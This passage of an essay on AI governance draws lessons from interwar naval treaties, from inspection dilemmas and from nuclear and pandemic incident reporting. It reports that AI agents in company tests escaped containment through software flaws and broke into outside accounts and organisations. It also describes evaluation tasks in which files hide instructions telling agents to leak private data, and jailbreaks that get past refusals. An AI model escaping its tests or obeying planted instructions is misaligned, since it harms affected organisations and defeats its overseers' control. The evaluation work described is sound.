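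The argument that followed concerned two articles of the constitution. Article 11 gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces, which the military treated as independent of the cabinet. Article 12 covered the size and organisation of the forces, on which the cabinet advised him. Hamaguchi's government treated a limit on ships as a matter of size. His opponents replied that overriding the chief of the Naval General Staff violated the emperor's supreme command, which would mean that no elected government could limit the navy without the navy's consent.

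The opposition party, the Seiyūkai, sided with the navy. On 25 April its president, Inukai Tsuyoshi, used a statement by Katō to attack the government in parliament. Parliament had no vote on ratification, so the Seiyūkai could embarrass Hamaguchi but not stop the treaty. To embarrass him, it endorsed a doctrine that would have weakened its own future governments. The two parties were so polarised that the Seiyūkai preferred allying with the admirals to joining the government in defending civilian control.

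Hamaguchi prevailed, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930. In return, his government had to promise the navy more money. The navy asked for 500 million yen and would not accept less than 378 million, which undercut one of the treaty's purposes.

In November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and Hamaguchi died of the wound the following August. Foreign Minister Shidehara Kijūrō stood in for him after the shooting and, in February 1931, told a parliamentary committee that the treaty could not have endangered the country because the emperor had ratified it. Opposition members accused Shidehara of hiding behind the emperor, and their shouting halted the committee.

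In September 1931 Japanese army officers staged an explosion on a railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese, and began occupying the region without the cabinet's permission. Inukai became prime minister that December. On 15 May 1932 a group led by young naval officers shot him dead at his residence. He had helped spread the claim that civilians were infringing on the navy's authority, but his killers had much broader grievances than the treaty. They also resented the political parties and big business in general. Japan had no more party cabinets until after the Second World War.

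### Withdrawal

The next two prime ministers, Saitō Makoto and Okada Keisuke, were admirals who had supported the London treaty, according to the National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions*. Japan nevertheless left the naval treaties while they led the government. Hall calls Saitō's government militarist, a label that fits Saitō himself poorly.

Supporters of naval limits lost their allies inside the Japanese navy. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes a growing revolt within the Naval General Staff against the Navy Ministry's policy of accepting limits. In 1933 and 1934, Navy Minister Ōsumi Mineo forced several pro-treaty officers to retire, including Yamanashi Katsunoshin, who as vice-minister had helped win the navy's consent in 1930. Supporters of the treaty also risked violence. Time's *All Honorable Men* reported that a student armed with a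 dagger went to the home of Admiral Takarabe Takeshi, one of the London negotiators.

Japan now demanded the same naval ceiling as Britain and the United States. When they refused, it gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice and allowed no exit before 31 December 1936, so Japan left lawfully and almost as early as it could. An American diplomat, in a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, advised against punishing Japan for "doing something she has a legal right to do". Some of the other signatories had little regret. *Full Security* (1934), in the Northern Advocate, reported a French reaction of "so much the better".

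Japanese delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936. American newspapers were calm, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and one cheerfully welcomed a naval race. In March, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty limiting battleship guns to 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any Washington signatory had not accepted it by April 1937, and it did rise after Japan refused.

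### The World Disarmament Conference

While the naval system was weakening, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, held much more ambitious talks. About sixty countries met in Geneva in February 1932 to discuss limits on land, sea and air weapons together.

Germany and France disagreed on the starting point. The 1919 peace treaty had limited Germany's army to 100,000 soldiers and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines. German governments demanded equality of rights, meaning that other countries should disarm to Germany's level or let Germany rearm. France had a smaller population and a weaker industrial base, so equal armies would have left it at a disadvantage in a long war. It wanted guarantees of help before it disarmed, and proposed that countries put their heaviest weapons at the League's disposal.

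Two other proposals were meant to get around this problem. In June 1932 the American president, Herbert Hoover, suggested abolishing tanks, bombers and large mobile guns and cutting other forces by about a third. Equal percentage cuts would have left the strongest armies strongest and done nothing to ease French fears. In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed allowing France, Germany and Italy 200,000 soldiers each in Europe. This would have doubled the German army and sharply reduced the French one.

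Germany left the talks in July 1932 and returned that December, after the other main powers accepted its equality in principle within a system of security for all. Adolf Hitler became chancellor the next month. In October 1933 Britain, with French and American support, proposed a trial period of several years under international supervision before the heavily armed countries would disarm. On 14 October Germany left both the conference and the League. Hitler then held a referendum in which about 95% of voters officially approved the withdrawal, though he had already banned all other parties. In January 1934 he was still demanding equality of rights, according to a chronology hosted by ibiblio.

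Nationalism clearly helped Hitler turn Germany's exit from the disarmament talks into a triumph at home. But before he took power, Germany had already demanded equality in arms and walked out once over it. It had also begun to rearm secretly in the 1920s. A democratic Germany might have stayed longer and accepted a compromise, but it would have wanted much of the same thing.

### Why the limits failed

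Hall reports that two classes of Japanese cruiser, declared at 10,000 tons, were about 3,000 tons heavier. Inspectors could have caught this cheating, but they could not have stopped Japan from giving notice under the treaty, so weak verification does not explain its exit.

The depression is a better candidate, because it discredited the Minseitō and helped extreme nationalists recruit. But it also affected Britain and the United States, which stayed in the treaties, and it gave every government a reason to spend less on ships. It probably mattered most by weakening the politicians who defended the treaties against the armed forces.

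Japan also had a real conflict of interest with the United States over China. Katō's staff argued in 1930 that a weaker navy would let Washington put pressure on Japanese policy there. Japan's conquest of Manchuria made a clash more likely and a stronger fleet more useful. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* accordingly blames a return to competition between great powers. But army officers, not the cabinet, began that conquest. As with the American reversals described earlier, Japan's interests depended partly on who decided them.

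Military autonomy seems to have been the decisive reason Japan abandoned the limits. Voters gave Hamaguchi a majority during the London negotiations, so public nationalism alone did not defeat his policy. After 1932, pro-treaty prime ministers could not save the limits because the navy could bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply a minister. Nationalist feeling gave the officers popular support, but they did not fully control it. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity campaign, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the invasion of Manchuria, and began trying to regain it in 1933.

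The treaties may have strengthened the nationalists. Hall thinks they did, and calls the 5:3 ratio a disastrous mistake because it offended the Japanese and isolated the leaders who had accepted it. The ratio was easy to resent because it was plainly unequal, while the advantages Japan gained from the ban on bases took some explaining. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, a former American codebreaker, made matters worse by revealing that his office had read Japan's secret instructions during the Washington talks.

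Even so, the Washington ratio had been in force for years before Japanese politics broke down. American restrictions on Japanese immigration also caused resentment, and the army's ambitions in Manchuria did not depend on battleship numbers. Without a treaty, the United States could have outbuilt Japan by much more than five to three. The treaties gave nationalists a grievance and people to blame, but they probably did not create the movement that ended the treaty system.

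Hall also complains that after 1931 the treaties restrained Britain and the United States more than Japan, but his own evidence shows that in 1930 only Japan was at or near its limits in every class of smaller ship. Tight budgets therefore held back American cruiser building at least as much as the treaty did. The ban on Pacific bases was a more serious constraint. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) is more favourable and treats the interwar treaties as an example of mutual benefit. The treaties benefited at least Britain and the United States, which later fought on the same side, by ending a costly contest between them.

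### How far the comparison with AI holds

A few countries lead in AI, and their lead brings prestige as well as military advantage, as it did with battleships in 1921. Limits on AI could also shift competition instead of ending it. Navies that could not build battleships built cruisers, and developers facing a limit on the computing power used to train a model might put more effort into better algorithms.

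Counting is much harder for AI than it was for warships. The Washington negotiators could list every capital ship by name, and a commentary in 19FortyFive observes that battleships were "easy to define and hard to hide". Large data centres are the nearest equivalent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds qualified grounds for optimism in the nuclear record about verifying limits on AI development that needs a lot of computing power. But Hall describes naval technology between the wars as advancing extremely slowly, so tonnage remained a reasonable guide to strength. In AI, by contrast, the same chips can produce much more capable models as training methods improve.

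Scrapping a warship is also easier to verify than deleting an AI model. The Washington treaty gave a country six months to strip a discarded ship of its guns and other fighting equipment and eighteen months to finish disposing of it, usually by sinking it or breaking it up. Other countries could see whether the ship was gone. A company can delete a model's weights in front of an inspector and still keep a copy elsewhere.

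Checking an AI limit would probably require much more intrusion than the naval powers accepted. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which reviews nuclear, chemical and biological agreements as well as export controls, suggests that it may take on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, notes that the transparency that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses for a rival to exploit. A model's code could reveal far more than a ship's length and draught did, so a nationalist government would find it easy to argue against letting foreigners see it.

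The governments that signed the 1922 naval treaty owned the ships and could order their destruction. Private shipyards lost business, and Hall describes how one British combine became the only supplier of naval guns and armour, but the yards had few other customers for battleships. AI companies, by contrast, own their models and sell them to the public, so a government that accepted a limit would have to impose it on them by law or persuade them to keep it. Today's voluntary commitments are also easier to abandon than the naval treaties were, since a company can rewrite its safety framework at any time, whereas Japan had to give two years' notice to withdraw.

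No AI company can bring down a cabinet as the Japanese navy could. A closer parallel to the Naval General Staff would be a military or intelligence agency that claimed the sole right to judge whether its country could safely accept a limit. The director of the National Security Agency has a much narrower power of this kind under the American order of June 2026. The president can still overrule the director, but Hamaguchi's successors could not safely overrule their admirals.

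Arms control is also harder to sustain when many actors can obtain a technology and one defection tempts others to follow, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes. Five naval powers could settle most of the battleship question among themselves, but the United States and China could settle less of the AI question if developers in other countries were only months behind.

Countries could agree to require any AI model with a certain dangerous ability to pass the same tests before release. This rule would resemble the Washington treaty's maximum size for a battleship, which was the same for every country and so, unlike the 5:3 ratio, gave nationalists no inferior rank to resent. It would also restrict the leading country first, because its developers would reach that ability before anyone else's.

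## Letting foreign institutes test a country's AI models

Countries can hold every dangerous model to the same tests only if foreign evaluators can run those tests or trust whoever does. Shared testing limits nobody and needs no treaty, so it should be one of the easier kinds of cooperation on AI safety. But in 2026 it caused a dispute between the United States and Britain, two close allies.

### What an evaluator needs

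An evaluator needs much more than an ordinary customer account to find out whether a model can break into computer networks, but each extra kind of help can reveal confidential information.

| What the evaluator needs | Reason | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | To run each test many times | Knowledge of what the model can do, or the model itself |
| A version without safeguards | Refusals hide abilities | A tool that an attacker could use at once |
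| Secure computers | An agent under test might attack real systems | Records of successful attacks, if someone breaks in |
| Sensitive test questions | Models may have seen public questions in training | Knowledge about weapons and hacking |

A developer can let evaluators query a model on its own servers or give them a copy of the weights. If the developer runs the model, it can see the evaluator's questions. If the evaluator runs a copy, anyone who breaks into the evaluator's computers can steal the weights. One side has to trust the other, unless engineers can build computers that keep both the questions and the weights secret.

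Safeguards distort test results because a model that refuses a task looks much like one that can't do it. Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses nine requests in ten. An evaluator testing the public version would record a success rate of 6%. An attacker who used a jailbreak to get around the refusals would get the full 60%.

Test questions can also leak from a government to a foreign company. A good test of whether a model can help make biological weapons has to contain some knowledge of how to make them. If the questions get into training data, later models will also score higher without being more capable. According to the AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart therefore recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks.

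Nobody has settled how much access evaluators need. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice for developers asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI also expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated, so the amount of information that can leak will probably grow too.

### The dilemma of inspection and secrecy

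Arms inspections have long raised a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes two states, A and B. B could secretly arm, and A would reward it for not doing so. Inspectors help A see whether B is cheating, but they may also learn where B's bases are weak or how good its other weapons are, which A could exploit in a war. A deal has to give A enough information to reassure it, but not so much that B is no longer safe.

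The trade-off is easier to see in a much simplified version of their model, in which avoiding an arms race saves 10 units that A can use to reward B, and cheating is worth 3 units to B. A catches cheating with probability *p* and then withdraws the reward. If inspection also teaches A things worth *L* in a conflict, A must keep at least *L* of the savings, or it would do better to break the deal. That leaves at most 10 − *L* for B, which is enough to make B comply if *p*(10 − *L*) is at least 3.

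| How A checks | *p* | *L* | B's expected loss from cheating | B complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying from outside | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Inspection that reveals little else | 0.6 | 2 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Inspection that reveals a lot | 0.6 | 6 | 2.4 | No |

Once *L* exceeds 7, no deal works, even if A is certain to catch cheating.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide, because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France refused to disarm without them. Limits on capital ships avoided the problem because spies could count the ships. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor without the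 other's help.

This theory conflicts with the view that nationalism is the main obstacle. Earlier scholars often blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block a deal only because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would reveal too much. If that is right, the technology being inspected matters more than who governs. According to the description of her 2026 book, Vaynman goes further, arguing that political change at home can make arms control possible because the uncertainty it causes gives rivals a reason to hedge.

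Politicians still have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that neither number came from technical experts. The two countries then signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. A nationalist government could block a deal by insisting on an impossible standard of proof.

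An evaluator can't examine a frontier AI model's dangerous uses without learning about its valuable ones. In this respect, the model is more like a fermenter than a missile silo. Daley contrasts the two because silos are easy to recognise from outside, while fermenters can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Britain, however, was not checking whether the United States was obeying a limit, and neither country expected to fight the other. British testers could also find flaws that American companies would want to fix. *L* should therefore have been small between these allies, and the benefits of testing should have been large.

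### When a model becomes a national asset

A government can raise *L* simply by treating its companies' models as part of its national security. RUSI calls this "securitisation", a security studies term for presenting an issue as a threat so grave that a small group may handle it outside ordinary politics. One of RUSI's examples is the classified threshold in the American order of June 2026, because nobody outside that group can see which models the threshold covers.

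Sharing a model with an ally then has drawbacks that it did not have before. The ally gains abilities that only the owner had, and someone could steal the model from the ally's computers as well as the owner's. The ally's officials may also publish findings that embarrass the owner's companies. In the earlier games, *k* was the weight a government put on staying ahead of a rival. If the government also wants to stay ahead of its allies, *k* applies to them too.

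Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks a British-led network that relies on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad (summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). He thinks American officials have started to see British testing this way. He called any British strategy that depends on the country's institute for more than two years "unserious".

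### What the Network has tested

The Network's first joint exercise involved almost no confidential information. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, on public benchmarks of school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages.

The Singaporean, British and American teams got different results when they tested the same model. On the mathematics test, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the teams compared code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 with the American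 team's detailed instructions, almost ten points higher than with the British team's basic ones.

The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages and had nine participants. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders and Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia as the other participants. It does not list the United States. The results came out on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, so much of the work probably took place under Joe Biden. American absence from joint tests may therefore have begun before the change of government.

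The same nine participants ran the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three bodies that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send someone's private data to a stranger. A third kind was a harmless but careless request, such as to post a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

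The larger model, whose weights were private, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. The institutes also failed agents that refused a harmless task or couldn't operate their tools, so a failure didn't always mean dangerous behavior. Each result came from a single run, and three tasks were enough to move a score by two percentage points, so the participants' joint report presents the exercise as a study of methods more than of the models.

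People disagreed over what counted as safe. One task raised the question of whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In other cases, agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification. Human annotators counted this as a failure, but some of the models acting as judges counted it as a pass. Depending on the language, one judge model's ratings differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Both models' ratings were usually more lenient than the humans', but were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. These disagreements had little to do with national interest, and most could have arisen among colleagues in a single office.

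The institutes also found a way to test for fraud and leaks with less access. Singapore ran the main tests and sent the transcripts to the other institutes, which judged them in their own languages, so only one institute needed access to the private model. This could work for other tests too, as long as every country trusts the one with access and the transcripts are safe to share, which might not be true of a transcript of a successful cyberattack.

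### The Network's guidance

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). To address a problem the first exercise had exposed, it separates how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. Evaluators should score all models in the same way, but they need not give every model the same instructions, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. To find the limit of a model's ability, evaluators may rewrite prompts repeatedly to reduce refusals, provided they record each change and its effect.

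The guide also tells evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgement on a sample of answers. It warns that automation tempts people to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

The guide covers only automated tests that somebody else has already written. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and how to interpret results. Evaluators need the most sensitive access in these areas, and the guide has no section on how to get it. The members have agreed on a good deal, mostly where agreeing requires them to give up little. They plan to work on agents next.

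### Mythos and Fable, April to July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners a preview of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls that foreign diplomats were frustrated because the programme initially admitted only American participants. Britain's institute got access anyway. That month it reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

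Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, on 9 June. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, including its own foreign employees. It responded by cutting off all customers, including Americans.

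In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official explained the block by saying that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding.

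Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had also offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and that the controls took that away within days.

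The administration then eased the controls in two steps. By 26 June it had let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, but only to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the American government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

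In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest AI models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' reprint of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

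Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to approved partners. It did not give the model to the British institute beforehand, which the Financial Times described as a first for a major model. In the same month, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that both companies had released new models two days earlier. British testers could still use publicly released models like any other customer, so they mainly lost the chance to warn of problems before release. They had no such access to Mythos 5.1, which was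 not on public sale.

The administration dropped the request by 11 October, about two and a half weeks after Politico revealed it. American developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The evidence is stronger for some of these events than for others.

| Claim | Basis |
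|---|---|
| The US restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June | Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's public statement |
| Washington refused Britain an exemption | Press report |
| The British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Financial Times report, and the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked companies to hold back new models | Unnamed American official, confirmed by an unnamed British one |
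| The White House made Anthropic withhold Mythos 5.1 | Inference |
| The White House dropped its request | Press report and a British minister on the record |

British officials suspected that American AI companies were turning protectionist to please the administration, and there is some support for this. The American official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model", which would include Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in announcing the model, wrote that only American organisations could use it and that it was working with the government to admit more partners. If Anthropic needs the government's cooperation to add partners, it may exclude one without an explicit order.

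But around the same time, OpenAI gave the institute its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it to the public. So there was no complete American ban on British testing in early September. There could still have been a rule that American officials go first, because they might already have examined Astra. The models also differed in ways that matter for security. OpenAI was about to sell Astra to the public, while Mythos 5.1 had weaker safeguards and went only to approved partners.

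Anthropic might also have had its own reasons for leaving the British institute out. It was in a court fight with the Pentagon, which had called it a risk to the military's supply chain, and may have wanted to avoid another dispute. The institute had also recently criticised the behaviour of Anthropic's agents, but Anthropic published its own review of similar incidents in September, so it does not seem to have been hiding them. Anthropic gave no public explanation for the decision in the weeks after the launch.

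### The American case and the allies' reply

The best American argument for delaying foreign access is that a model that can attack a network can help defenders repair their systems only if they use it before attackers do. Each new holder makes a leak slightly more likely, so a government might reasonably secure its own hospitals and power grids before sharing the model abroad. The British institute's own tests of Mythos in April suggest that the danger was real.

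This argument justifies a short delay better than the June controls. A jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner, so a flaw in the safeguards was a reason to restrict everyone. The controls also shut out security experts in allied countries, which use much of the same software. If a British team finds and reports a flaw in a widely used program, American users get the fix too. Chatham House adds that imposing controls just before release does nothing to slow the development of more dangerous models.

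The allies also argued that the restrictions would hurt American interests. The administration wanted other countries to adopt American AI, but Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, compares the June controls to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance, after which European governments looked for alternatives to American technology. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Kerry counts 46 countries spending public money on about 135 AI projects of their own. Most of those projects began before June, so the controls may have strengthened the movement but did not start it.

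Some critics blamed Britain itself. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain would get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, instead said governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there.

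### Nationalist, security and commercial obstacles

One way to separate nationalism from security is to ask whether an equally secure American institute would have faced the same restriction. In September it would not have, since comparable American organisations received Mythos 5.1, according to the Financial Times. The former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage also thinks the British institute has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart. When Politico asked why the White House wanted to go first, the senior official's answer began, "Because they're American companies". The official also mentioned protecting American systems, but the first reason concerns who owns the technology and would apply equally to harmless and dangerous models.

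The June controls are harder to classify. A specific security worry prompted them, and the administration first asked Anthropic for a pause that would have affected Americans too. When Anthropic refused, the administration turned to export controls, which separate people by nationality whatever the reason for using them. The refusal to exempt Britain looks more nationalist, though a government in a hurry might refuse every exemption to avoid arguing about each one. The decision to readmit only American organisations on 26 June also looks more nationalist, but these were the easiest for American officials to vet.

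Companies have their own reasons to limit access. RUSI says developers hesitate to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is also their regulator and could use what it finds against them. Developers would have the same worry about a regulator at home, so nationalism doesn't explain it. RUSI adds that giving the American government early access can help a company win public contracts. A company that wants contracts from a nationalist government has a commercial reason to do what that government wants, which makes it difficult to tell commercial caution from nationalism.

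The speed of the reversals counts against a purely technical explanation. The June controls lasted eighteen days, and the September request collapsed soon after it became public. New safeguards help explain the first reversal, but the second is harder to explain that way because nobody announced any change in the institute's security or in the models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Coe and Vaynman's dilemma was present throughout, so decisions in Washington better explain why the answer changed so quickly.

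The easy reversal is also a problem for Britain, because the White House could renew the request just as easily. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

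## Telling other countries about AI incidents and risks

After an AI incident, other countries usually depend on the government or company responsible to tell them about it, and both may have good reasons to keep quiet.

### Reasons to stay silent

A country can lose markets by reporting a danger honestly. In November 2021 South Africa told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Within two days Britain, the EU and the United States moved to restrict travel from southern Africa. South African officials complained that other countries were punishing them for good science.

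A government may also withhold a report because it would expose a weakness to a partner whose trust the government needs. After a fire at Britain's Windscale reactor in October 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full report of the official inquiry secret. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again, and feared that evidence of British mistakes would put Congress off. Britain released the report thirty years later. Macmillan was trying to protect international cooperation, so secrecy alone is weak evidence that a government opposes such cooperation.

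AI companies have similar worries. A company that admits its agents escaped from a test also gives rivals a hint of what its unreleased models can do. OpenAI had such an escape to report in July 2026. At the time, it was preparing for a possible stock-market listing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), and seeking American government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

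The main argument for reporting incidents is that it lets others fix the same problem. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that other companies also use. OpenAI told Artifactory's developer, JFrog, and helped test the fixes. Days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and announced that its models had broken into three organisations (Faegre Drinker, 2026). A country that shares such warnings can also expect some in return.

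Suppose a government loses 3 units through blame and lower sales if it reports an incident, and 10 if it hides the incident and outsiders find out. It does better to report when the chance of discovery is above 30%. Now suppose the report would also save a rival 4 units, and the government counts half of that gain as its own loss (a *k* of 0.5 in the earlier games). The government then loses 5 units by reporting, so it stays silent unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. If partners who discovered a cover-up would withhold warnings worth another 5 units, the threshold falls to about 33%.

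Nationalism can make a country more inclined to stay silent about an AI incident, and so can a low chance of being found out. Other countries can detect radiation and viruses that cross their borders, but an AI model that misbehaves inside a company's own network may leave no trace outside it.

### What populist governments report

In *Global Governance under Populism* (2024), Carnegie, Clark and Zucker tested whether populist governments give international organisations less scientific information than others do. They expected populists to share less for two reasons. Populists may damage the agencies that collect the data, as when Jair Bolsonaro's government in Brazil purged scientists who were cataloguing deforestation in the Amazon. Populists may also withhold data they have, because they distrust foreign experts and don't want an international body to use it against them.

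The researchers used national statistics from the World Bank's World Development Indicators to check whether figures on health and the environment were missing more often when a populist was in power. They separated the figures that governments supply from those that other bodies estimate, since a government can most easily withhold its own. They tested accuracy by examining governments' reported greenhouse gas emissions. They also interviewed senior officials at health, environment and energy organisations, one of whom compared getting data from populist governments to "pulling teeth".

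Populist governments supplied significantly less scientific information, and what they did supply was less accurate. The gap was most consistent in figures that came directly from governments. Reporting tended to recover after populists left office, so poverty or a permanently weak statistics office is a less likely explanation.

The gap is statistically significant but may not be large, and the study is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its importance for AI. It compares governments that differ in many other ways, and a crisis that brings a populist to power might also disrupt data collection. Delays in routine statistics, such as pollution figures, also do much less damage than delays in urgent warnings. Carnegie and her colleagues give COVID-19 as an example of populists withholding information from the WHO, but one of the works they cite for this appeared in 2019,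 before the pandemic.

Tanzania's government stopped publishing COVID-19 case numbers in the spring of 2020, under President John Magufuli. It resumed in 2021, after Magufuli died and his successor took over.

Companies, rather than governments, hold most of the information about AI incidents and risks. A populist government could therefore do the most damage by weakening the agency that receives companies' reports or by forbidding it to share them with other countries.

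### Chernobyl and the nuclear notification convention

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement.

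Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union signed it on the first day. The convention applies when an accident has released, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected when and where it happened and what kind of accident it was. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them.

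Nationalism explains little of the Soviet delay in reporting the Chernobyl accident. Concern for national prestige probably made officials reluctant to admit the accident to the West, but they also hid the danger from their own people and let the May Day parade in Kyiv go ahead. Officials in Moscow were poorly informed at first because the plant's managers reported that the reactor was intact. The Soviet nuclear industry had a long habit of secrecy, and its staff feared their superiors.

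The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents requires a country to report an accident only if the radiation released could endanger people in another country. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant called Mayak, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if there had been one. Vladimir Putin's government was strongly nationalist, but that may not explain the denial, since the Soviet Union had concealed a much worse accident at the same plant in 1957.

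### COVID-19 and the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country, though there is no penalty for breaking them. A government must assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours and, if it may become an international emergency, notify the WHO within another 24. Officials must report an outbreak that meets any two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO can also act on information from other sources and ask a government to confirm it, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

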